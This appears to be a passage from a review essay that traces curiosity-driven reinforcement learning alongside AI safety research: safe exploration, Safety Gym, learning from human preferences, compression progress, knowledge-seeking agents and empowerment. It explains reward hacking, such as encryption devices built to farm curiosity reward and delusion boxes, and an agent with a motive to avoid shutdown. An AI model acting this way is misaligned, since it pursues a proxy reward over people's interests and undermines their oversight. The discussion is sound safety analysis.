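The theory offers two ways to settle conflicts between desires. In a hard hierarchy, the robot must fully satisfy some desires before others can influence it, so it never accepts a broken object in return for a cleaner house. In a soft arrangement, each desire has a priority that multiplies its utilities. Suppose dusting a shelf has a utility of 0.8 and a priority of 1, and the likely damage to a vase has a utility of −0.2 and a priority of 3. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the robot dusts the shelf despite the likely damage. If damage has a priority of 5, the total is −0.2 and the robot leaves the shelf alone. Baldassarre and colleagues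 propose raising the priority of safety when children or animals are present.

The apparently safer option, a hard hierarchy, might keep a robot from ever moving, because it forbids any risk of damage. The theory does not specify how much risk to allow, and learning what to avoid is also a problem. In the revised version, the robot explores a new place and stores the high-utility states it finds as goals. This works for fruit in baskets, but a robot that learned what to avoid in the same way would have to break something to discover that breaking it was bad. The designer would need to build in a way to recognise fragile or private things beforehand, and "do not break things" is much easier to state than to define in terms of camera images.

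An imagined scenario, which nobody ran as an experiment, illustrates the theory. A new robot has a need for company, a need for energy, and an empty mission. The need for company gives the maximum utility of 1 when the robot is in a place where it sees a smiling human. The need for energy gives utility only when the robot is touching the charger. That utility is 1 minus the battery level, so a battery at 0.3 gives 0.7. The user watches what the robot does and gradually refines its purposes, for example by telling it "well done". But the user can correct the robot only after it has acted, which is acceptable if it has pestered people and less acceptable if it has already opened the bag.

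In 2024 Baldassarre and colleagues said the wider problem of aligning AI with human values was beyond their scope. In their revised paper, they review research on the problem, from safe exploration to systems that resist being switched off, and cite alignment researchers for nearly all the dangers they describe. They call this research extremely important, but say it has not dealt extensively with how to align a robot while preserving the benefits of its autonomy.

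### Learning to handle blue objects

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre were the first to test the idea, in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025). The test concerned only efficiency, as they wanted to stop robots from wasting limited learning time on things their users don't care about.

They used a simulated robot arm on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. The user speaks a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". One program turns the speech into text, another detects the objects on the table, and a language model picks out the objects that matter. The arm then starts its exploration near one of them. Its reward has three equally weighted parts:

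- disagreement among several forward models, which is the curiosity reward of LEXA, the existing system on which they built
- a reward of 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a chosen object
- a reward of 1 when a chosen object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height

The researchers trained the robot with a purpose involving either blue or green objects. The red cube was always a distraction. They then tested the robot on 24 goals, each given as a picture.

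| Kind of goal | Number | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up a posture | 6 | Joints close to the target positions |
| Reaching a cube | 2 | Reaching the blue or the green cube |
| Pushing a cube | 8 | Cube within 15 cm of the target |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 8 | Cube in the correct box |

They compared it with LEXA and with their own version of ALAN, whose code was not available. LEXA had nine training runs and every other condition had three. The robots with a purpose did clearly better on goals involving the chosen cube. They learned to pick it up and place it in a box, which neither of the other systems had begun to learn. They did somewhat worse with the other cube and about the same on postures.

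The losses on the other cube show that the purpose redirected the robot's learning. How much the purpose contributed to the gains is less clear, because the robot also received a reward for lifting, which the competing systems did not, and lifting is the difficult part of putting a cube in a box. Giving LEXA the same lifting reward for all three cubes would have separated the two effects. Cartoni and colleagues point out that the robot also improved at pushing and placing, which were not directly rewarded.

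The experiment included nothing the robot had to avoid. The cubes could not break, no object was private, and the robot lost only time by touching the red cube. The theory allows for purposes with negative utility, but this test used only positive ones.

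## What became of these warnings in deep reinforcement learning?

Deep RL researchers kept the warning about noise because ignoring it lowered their agents' scores. They mostly set aside the warning about physical harm because their agents lived in simulators. Other researchers studied harm separately, under the name "safe exploration", and work on learning from human preferences brought back the human teacher. Neither line of work draws much on developmental robotics, although one early method of learning from human approval first appeared at a developmental conference.

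| Warning or idea in the older work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A reward for prediction error traps the agent in noise | Deep RL researchers cited it, judged the usual remedy too expensive, and met the trap again in games. Some later went back to rewarding improvement. |
| A curious robot can do dangerous things | Curiosity researchers set it aside in simulators. Safe exploration dealt with it separately. |
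| A learner should not fully control its own reward | Burda and colleagues ran into it again, when an agent with a remote control could reward itself without making progress. |
| Other drives can compete with curiosity | Safe exploration reached a similar idea, limits on harm, by way of engineering. |
| People should guide what the robot learns | Learning from human approval began partly among developmental researchers, but the best-known deep RL method follows other work. |

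### When dying is just another step

Reinforcement learning agents usually get a signal when an episode ends, for instance when the player loses the last life, and they count everything after that point as zero. In their large-scale study of agents driven by curiosity alone, Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it reveals part of the task and would have hidden what curiosity itself contributed. An agent whose only reward is one point for every step it survives can score well at *Breakout*. If the rewards are negative, an agent that gets the signal learns to end the game as fast as it can.

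Without the signal that a game has ended, the return includes rewards from the next game, and death becomes an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". In practice it usually was boring, because dying sent the agents back to the familiar start of the game, so they learned to stay alive. If dying led somewhere new, agents trained on the same reward could learn to seek it.

A year earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had hidden lost lives and game endings from their agents for much the same reason. They wanted the agents to learn only from human judgements. In their simulated robot tasks, though, they replaced the ending with a penalty so that a robot could still learn not to fall over. The purely curious agents received no penalty, since it would have given them information about the task.

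*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which introduced RND (a bonus for unfamiliar screens), adds an argument about risk. Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay some familiar scenes. But an agent that expects no reward after "game over" might be "overly risk averse".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safe path is worth 10 units of future curiosity reward, and that a difficult jump succeeds 30% of the time and leads to a room worth 30. If a failed jump ends all future reward, jumping is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the agent stays on the path. If the agent can start again and expects 8 units from the new game, jumping is worth 9 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6, so the agent jumps.

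The change did help exploration. With curiosity as their only reward, agents found more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* when the return continued after death, and one run found 21. With the game's own reward added, agents still found more rooms but scored about the same. Only the curiosity return continued after death, because an agent could otherwise have collected an easy game reward near the start, died and repeated this indefinitely.

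### Dancing with skulls

Under the heading "Dancing with skulls", the RND paper also reports that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall*.

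"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the RND bonus stays high for dangerous states because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. For example, an agent can stand on a safe ledge for a thousand steps, but jumping over a skull takes only a moment.

A chart of the bonus during one game fits this explanation. Burda and colleagues link eight of the numbered peaks to narrow escapes from enemies and four to lost lives. The chart covers only one game, though, and they say only that rarity "might" be the cause. They also do not report whether the agent still danced with skulls when death cut off its curiosity reward, and that cutoff could matter as much as rarity.

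This problem is closer to that of the robot that learns which cups break by dropping them. It differs from the noisy TV because an agent can learn to dodge a skull. A reward for learning progress might not prevent it, since an agent that is getting better at dodging is making progress.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had warned about this kind of exploration two years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They pointed out that an agent that explores according to a consistent plan could do more harm than one that acts at random. A curious agent can repeatedly return to the laser gates, which an agent pressing random buttons seldom reaches.

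### Is a simulator a good enough excuse?

The argument is sound as a defence of the experiments. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* can't hurt anyone, and Amodei and colleagues themselves use Atari as an example of a setting where bad exploration can do only limited harm.

It is a weaker defence of the reward. In the example above, the agent jumps because a new game is worth 8 units to it. A robot that falls down the stairs doesn't get a new game, so its designers would have to change how it adds up its rewards before using it outside the simulator. The curiosity researchers also wanted agents to reuse their skills on later tasks, and an agent that keeps its skills may keep its risky behaviour too.

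There is little evidence from real robots. ALAN, which Cartoni and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, originally ran on a real robot arm in 2023. It explored two play kitchens, driven partly by a reward for moving objects. Play kitchens, like the play mat of 2007, contain little that can break. The walking robot Leo did damage itself while exploring, but it was learning to walk, and its exploration was not curiosity-driven.

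The lack of reported accidents is not very reassuring, because researchers choose settings in which accidents are unlikely. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes the same habit in evolutionary computation, where researchers improve robots and programs by variation and selection. They design experiments to carry little risk from the start, so they deal with safe exploration outside the formal research and rarely study it.

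### Safe exploration as a separate topic

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the safety problems they discussed. They give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Engineers often program a fixed response to danger, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if they can anticipate everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid.

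They describe six other approaches:

- giving extra weight to rare disasters when judging a policy
- learning from demonstrations, so that less exploration is needed
- exploring in simulation first
- exploring freely only where the agent can recover from any mistake
- limiting the agent to actions that a trusted policy could recover from
- asking a person before doing anything risky

Developmental roboticists had used some of these without calling them safety measures. The play mat limited where the robot dog could explore, and SAIL's robot-sitter was a form of human oversight. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not seem to have taken them from developmental robotics. Its 170 references include no developmental work on curiosity. The closest are an introduction to empowerment and Mohamed and Rezende's deep RL paper on the same subject.

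In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that simulators would not be enough. They expected the difficulty of simulating people and other complex systems to push training into the real world. For this they recommended constrained RL, in which the agent has a reward r for the task and a separate cost c for harm:

maximise the expected total of r, while keeping the expected total of c ≤ d

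where d is a limit that a person sets. The announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Suppose careless driving earns $60 an hour with one collision, and careful driving earns $40 with 0.1 collisions. If the fine is $15, careless driving is more profitable, at $45 against $38.50. If it is $30, careful driving wins by $37 to $30. The switch comes at about $22, which a designer could not easily have known beforehand. In constrained RL the designer chooses an acceptable number of collisions instead, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car stays within it.

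Constraints seem well suited to a curious robot, which may have no task. Ray and colleagues point out that a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. It would also apply to a robot that is only playing.

### What the limits cost

Safety Gym, the benchmark that accompanied the paper, has 18 simulated environments with constraints. A robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box. Depending on the environment, it must also avoid marked hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, the wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. The table gives average results relative to PPO, which ignores the constraints. TRPO is a similar method. Ray and colleagues also tested CPO, an earlier method by Achiam and others that calculates a new penalty at every update.

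| Method | Task reward | Harm above the limit after training | Rate of harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

With adjustable penalties, the agents nearly stayed within the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the task reward. When controlling a four-legged robot, they earned almost nothing. This robot learned to walk with the unconstrained methods, but it did not learn to walk safely with any of the constrained ones.

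The last column matters most for exploration. Even the safest methods caused about a quarter as much harm during training as PPO. Ray and colleagues explain that ordinary RL agents, which have no model of the world and no store of past experience, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A robot trained this way in a real kitchen would break many cups before it learned to avoid them.

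The adjustable penalty also tends to swing back and forth. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains this by treating the penalty as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The standard method bases the penalty on the sum of all past violations. If the limit is 25 and the costs of three successive episodes are 45, 35 and 25, the violations are 20, 10 and 0. The sum is still 30 after the third episode, so the penalty is at its highest when the agent reaches the limit, and it pushes the agent further than necessary. Achiam and his co-authors damped the swings by adding one term that depends on the current violation and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing.

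Achiam worked on curiosity as well as safety. The first part of his thesis develops a reward for surprise and a method for learning skills without rewards, and the thesis cites Oudeyer and Kaplan on intrinsic motivation. The second part covers safe exploration, but no chapter is about a surprise-seeking agent under safety constraints. Safety Gym's standard tasks were poorly suited to studying that combination, because they reward the agent for every move towards the goal, which leaves it little need for curiosity.

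### Did safe exploration cite the roboticists?

In their review of related work, Ray and colleagues cite no developmental robotics. They mention "intrinsic fear", a penalty for unsafe behaviour that Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016. The name recalls the drives that roboticists once included alongside curiosity. For the idea of constraints, however, Ray and colleagues draw on engineering, including NASA's safety requirements.

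Later researchers built on the same few works. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues offered another such benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) cites Safety Gym, CPO and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with research on robots that learn to walk in the real world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) continues a line of research on safety filters, which step in when a learned policy is about to do something dangerous. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) still cited both Safety Gym and CPO.

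*ActSafe* (2024) comes closest to joining curiosity and safety. Its agents explore actively to learn about their environment, but under safety constraints, and its references cover both active exploration and constrained RL. Curious agents with limits on harm are now a subject of research, though that research came about through control and learning theory.

### A human trainer for Tetris

SAIL's robot-sitter had a "good" and a "bad" button. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), presented at the developmental conference ICDL, described a more systematic way to learn from such buttons. Knox and Stone knew of earlier attempts. In 2002, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues had tried clicker training, a technique for training animals, on a robot dog. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had added a person's rewards to those of a simulated environment, an approach known as socially guided learning. Knox and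 Stone objected that nobody had measured how well clicker training worked or shown that it would work on more complex tasks.

TAMER learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. It describes an action by how it changes a list of features. In *Tetris*, where falling blocks have to fill complete rows, there were 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. The prediction is a weighted sum:

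predicted approval = w₁ · (change in feature 1) + w₂ · (change in feature 2) + …

After each response from the trainer, the agent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose all the weights are zero, and the agent places a block that leaves one new hole. The prediction is 0, and the trainer gives −1. If the learning rate is 0.1, the weight for holes becomes −0.1, so the agent will now avoid making holes, all else being equal.

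TAMER chooses each action using only the approval predicted for that action, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer already thinks ahead when judging a move. The trainer's standards may rise as the agent improves, so the method weights recent feedback more heavily.

Nine people trained the agent, four of them with no background in computer science. The table compares this agent with agents that learned from the game alone.

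| Agent | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational RL | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest, but most of the other methods eventually played far better. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple learning rule limited the agent's performance, or that a weighted sum was too simple to describe what the trainers wanted.

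They also gave a safety reason for using a trainer. Long training wears out robots, and they recommended their method where training time or failure has real consequences, including "endangerment". This argument is clearer than the 2007 half-sentence about dangerous robots because it addresses the harm a robot does while learning and proposes shorter training as a remedy. But experiments in *Tetris* could not test whether that remedy works.

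### From approval to preferences

Nine years later, Christiano and colleagues used human judgement to train deep RL agents. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a score that explains these choices. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

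P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the clips' totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is 0.73. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. Meanwhile, an ordinary RL method trains the agent to maximise the predicted score. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits how much a single mistake distorts the model.

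With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the real reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

The method includes something like curiosity. It trains several reward models, and the person judges the clips on which the models' predictions differ most. Such disagreement is also a common curiosity reward, but here the predictions are about what people want. The researchers called this way of choosing clips a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

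TAMER is related to this method but is not its main source. Christiano and colleagues cite papers by Knox and Stone from 2009 and 2013 and Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis, but not the ICDL paper, so their citations don't show that TAMER first appeared at a developmental conference. They note that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, and describe its algorithm as less similar to theirs. They say they follow Riad Akrour and colleagues for the basic approach and Aaron Wilson and colleagues for the way they ask for comparisons. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) likewise describes the 2017 work as an extension of earlier research on preferences.

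The new method kept one part of the caregiver's role by having the teacher stay involved during training. Feedback had to continue as the agents changed, because when Christiano and colleagues collected it all at the start, the reward model learned only part of what mattered. In *Pong*, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

The method also left out curiosity. A robot-sitter watches a robot that explores for its own reasons, whereas in the 2017 experiments human judgements replaced the task reward and the agents had no curiosity reward. The feedback also comes after the behaviour, so it can teach a robot not to repeat a harmful action but cannot prevent the first one. Amodei and colleagues had considered having a person check risky actions beforehand, but they saw that an exploring agent may act too often, or too fast, for anyone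 to keep up, so the agent would have to judge which actions are worth asking about.

Human oversight can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two accidents involving self-driving cars, whose makers use data from cars on the road to improve their software. In both, the main problem was how people used the safety features, not whether the features worked. US investigators blamed one accident on the company's "inadequate safety culture". SAIL's "bad" button would have had the same weakness, because it worked only if the robot-sitter was paying attention.

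## What did alignment researchers make of curiosity as a goal for AI?

Curiosity researchers usually wanted a program that would learn faster or score higher, while alignment researchers asked what a far more capable AI would do if curiosity were its only goal. The question came up in October 2009, when Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He presented compression progress, the general theory that grew out of his early curiosity programs. After the talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, objected that an AI with this goal could get far more reward from worthless puzzles than from science or art.

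### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats understanding something as being able to describe it briefly. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can store many observations of falling apples in fewer bits, because the law predicts most of what happens.

In his design, the agent keeps a record h of everything it has sensed and done. A compressor, which could be a neural network, encodes this record, and a learning algorithm keeps improving the compressor. If C is the number of bits that a compressor needs, the curiosity reward is

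r = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

If the old compressor needs 10,000 bits and the new one needs 7,000, the reward is 3,000. Both compressors must encode the same record, because otherwise every new observation would count as a loss. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because the agent only has to store what it failed to predict. The formula therefore extends Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improvement in prediction.

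Schmidhuber used the theory to explain much of human behaviour. In his view, something is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting only while that number is still falling. We are bored by a song we have just heard ten times because there is nothing left to learn, and by one in a completely unfamiliar style because we can't find the pattern. He argued that scientists and artists both look for data with a pattern that nobody has noticed yet. He suggested testing the theory by asking people to rate their enjoyment as their predictions improved, but in 2008 most of his evidence about people was anecdotal, such as noticing himself grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling three balls.

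### Puzzles that come with the answer

Yudkowsky described his objection in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He said that science helps an agent compress its observations, but that the agent could do much better by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 256-bit key. An agent that can't break the encryption sees apparent noise and needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with the key, a short decryption program and the instruction "a million 1s". This saves almost a million bits, and the formula rewards the agent for the saving. Each new device uses a new key, so the agent can earn the same reward again with every device it builds.

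The device gets around the reward's protection against noise, because this noise becomes compressible as soon as the key appears. More careful measurement, like the kind that corrected the false progress of the robot opening and closing its eyes, would not help. The agent really finds a shorter description of its record, which is what the formula rewards.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the case in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that paying people to make science and art would give such an AI some of what it wants, but the devices would provide it far faster and without any people. They compare the mistake to one in evolutionary biology, where some researchers expected natural selection to produce predators that hold back for the good of the group. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues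 bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some of the beetles evolved to lay fewer eggs, and some became cannibals that preferred to eat larvae.

The beetles show that a selection process can meet a target in a way nobody would have chosen, but they aren't evidence about AI in particular. The encryption argument doesn't depend on them. It requires only an agent that can build the devices and foresee the reward. The curious programs of 2009 couldn't do this, but the kind of AI the conference was about might.

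### When does the objection work?

Moshe Looks of Google examined a similar objection, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). It involves a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. If a 100-bit seed produces a 200-bit sequence, an agent that learns the seed can compress the sequence by about 100 bits, and a longer seed saves more.

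Whether the agent gains anything from learning the seed depends on how it scores a description. If only length counts, an agent with unlimited time can store about the first 100 bits of the sequence and a short program that tries every possible seed until one produces those bits. That description is already as short as the seed, so revealing the seed brings no reward.

Schmidhuber had also suggested a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. Looks concluded that under this measure the gain from learning the seed would be very small, growing only with the logarithm of the seed's length. His calculation seems to leave out the bits that the searching program must store. The table includes them but omits the short code that all three programs need.

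| What the agent stores | Length in bits | Logarithm of running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 200 | 8 | 208 |
| The first 100 bits, plus a search through all seeds | 100 | 107 | 207 |
| The revealed seed | 100 | 8 | 108 |

Counted this way, the search is no better than storing everything, and revealing the seed still saves about 100 bits, so the objection also applies to the time-sensitive measure. Looks agreed that the objection matters in practice, because Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed.

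As a remedy, Looks proposed weighting compression progress by the kind of data, with zero weight for random-looking sequences and positive weight for things like books and human faces. He called this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The reward would then no longer be intrinsic in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense, because someone would have to decide which knowledge is worth having.

Looks's second caveat was about people. Schmidhuber's ideal observer chooses whatever sequence of experiences gives the most total progress, but people overvalue rewards that come soon. Psychologists often model this by dividing a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay. Under this model, a reward of 6 now beats a reward of 10 one step later, which is worth 5. Ten steps earlier, the larger reward is worth more, at 0.83 against 0.55. Looks suggested that people therefore prefer experiences that keep them from using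 up the pleasure too quickly. This is a criticism of the theory as psychology and has little bearing on whether an AI with the drive would be safe.

### What Schmidhuber claimed

Most people who know of the 2009 exchange know it from Yudkowsky, who told an audience in 2016 that Schmidhuber had offered "the one true utility function" for AI. Schmidhuber claimed less in his 2008 paper. He recommended building curiosity into agents because it should help them when other rewards are rare, and he said that many systems exist to solve problems that someone else has set. He kept the external reward from his 1991 program, so people could still penalise the agent, for example for bumping into a wall. As in 2005, he set aside the possibility that curiosity might be harmful. He may have gone further in the 2009 talk, which his page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*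 lists as "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity and Creativity".

An external reward would not solve the problem of the encryption devices. The formula does not limit the curiosity reward, so a long enough stream of 1s would outweigh any fixed penalty. Schmidhuber knew of this kind of objection by 2010, since Looks thanks him for helpful discussion.

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from about 2011, Schmidhuber put the probability that badly designed AI would wipe out humanity at "low for the next few months". But he expected that once someone published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, users would give their systems many different goals, some of which would conflict with human interests. He therefore thought that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", and that competition would decide which goals survived.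 His argument applies to relying on any single goal, including compression progress, because no one can make everybody use it.

In later interviews he was more optimistic. The Hindu summed up his view in its headline, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. He compares teaching an AI to raising children, who explore freely, get punished for burning ants with a lens, and gradually adopt their parents' values. He admits that nobody can prove they will always behave well. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says we need not fear AIs much smarter than us, because most beings care mainly about their own kind. This argument assumes that AIs will be largely indifferent to us, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that they will find us fascinating. An indifferent AI could also do harm if it wanted resources that people need.

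### Agents that seek only knowledge

The encryption devices exploit an agent's limited computing power. Another group of theorists asked what curiosity would mean for an agent with no such limit. They worked with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen. Nobody can build AIXI, but theorists can use it to separate a flaw in a goal from a flaw in the learning method.

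In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four agents with different goals, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes.

| What the agent seeks | What the box can supply | Does the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The highest reward signal at every step | Yes |
| A goal it recognises by its senses | The appearance of having reached the goal | Yes |
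| Correct predictions | An input that never changes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Only what the agent has told the box to show | No |

The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from the box because it can already predict what the box will display, having programmed it. Watching the display would also cut the agent off from the world, where there is still something to learn. The agent's goal depends on information it doesn't yet have, so it cannot satisfy the goal by choosing its own input.

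Ring and Orseau's agent still needed a definition of knowledge that would work in a world with chance events. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter provided one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). The agent gives each possible world ν a probability, and its reward is how far an observation shifts these probabilities:

gain = Σ new(ν) · log₂(new(ν) / old(ν))

Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely, one in which a lever turns on a lamp and one in which it doesn't. It pulls the lever and the lamp comes on. The probability of the first world rises from 0.5 to 1, so the gain is 1 · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If both worlds contain the same fair coin, tossing it doesn't change their probabilities, so the gain is zero, and for the same reason the agent isn't drawn to the noisy TV.

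Orseau and colleagues proved that the agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that it knows would trap it somewhere with nothing left to learn. Revealing a seed would not fool it, because it has unlimited time to search through all seeds, but a version that ran on a real computer could be fooled.

None of these results makes the agent safe for people, because its reward counts people only as things to learn about. The agent in the lamp example would earn the same bit if the lever released a poison and the agent learned whether the poison kills. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, if it expects to learn nothing afterwards. Ring and Orseau solved the problem of an agent deceiving itself, but not that of an agent harming others.

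### Trying everything

An agent that keeps exploring may also destroy itself. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter designed Inq, short for "inquisitive", an agent that seeks ordinary reward but explores more when it expects to learn more about its environment. They proved that if Inq plans only a limited distance ahead, its performance eventually approaches the best possible in any computable environment, a property called asymptotic optimality.

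The same researchers then showed the danger of that guarantee in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). To be sure of finding the best policy in every possible environment, an agent can never permanently rule out an action, because in some environment that action would be the best. If some actions are fatal, the agent will eventually try one. Cohen and colleagues proved that it will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The proof assumes, roughly, that in the real environment the agent doesn't reach a state where its reward is nearly perfect and it has no reason to look further.

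Caution at each step isn't enough to keep the agent alive. If every experiment has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 experiments and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. It could survive indefinitely only if the risk shrank fast enough, and then it would have to leave some possibilities untested.

RL theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, much as the Atari agents could start a new game. Cohen and colleagues thought this assumption was poor preparation for dangerous environments. Their alternative, Mentee, explores by letting a mentor act for it, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor in the long run. This is the formal proposal for curious agents closest to SAIL's robot-sitter, although the mentor explores for the agent instead of correcting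 it afterwards.

### How much can an agent influence?

Empowerment rewards an agent for having influence. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general measure of control that does not depend on any particular task. They treated the world as a communication channel that carries information from an agent's actions to its later sensations. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that it can carry:

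empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) that the agent could use to choose its actions.

An agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent in place, so only three outcomes are possible and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

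The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent chose all five actions equally often, it would stay in place three-fifths of the time, and its actions would convey only 1.37 bits. It reaches 1.58 bits by making the three outcomes equally likely. Over two steps, the values rise to log₂ 13 (3.70 bits) in the open and log₂ 6 (2.58 bits) in the corner. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner, even without a particular destination.

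A television with a remote control adds to an agent's empowerment, but random noise that the agent cannot affect does not. This is why the empowerment maximiser in Viteri and colleagues' analysis preferred the display to inspecting the machine.

### Power for people and power for machines

Christoph Salge and Polani suggested using empowerment to make robots helpful in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The robot would try to preserve its own empowerment, so that it keeps working; the person's empowerment, so that it doesn't injure or obstruct them; and the person's influence over the robot, so that it remains responsive. The appeal is that nobody has to list every kind of harm, since locking someone in a room and breaking their leg, for example, both reduce what they can do.

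Yuqing Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Most assistants try to infer a person's goal, and can make things worse if the inference is wrong. Theirs is trained to increase the person's control over the environment, whatever the goal. Since empowerment is hard to compute for continuous movements, they used an approximation that takes less computation, and the assistant helped people steer a simulated spacecraft. In 2025 Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues applied the principle to language models that help people write code. Their assistant fills in the predictable text and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

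Empowerment's weakness is that it counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of what they are. Amodei and colleagues pointed this out in 2016, when they considered penalising a robot's empowerment to limit its side effects. A button that cuts off power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. If someone writes down everything the agent does, it gains a great deal of empowerment but has almost no real impact. A penalty might also encourage a robot to smash a vase now so that it can't smash it later.

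Helping one person can also take power away from another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested an assistant in simulated grids with more than one person. An assistant trained to empower one of them sometimes greatly reduced what another could do. Counting everyone's empowerment together reduced the problem, but the assistant's user then earned less reward. An assistant for a household or a hospital would need a rule for deciding whose options matter more, and empowerment doesn't provide one.

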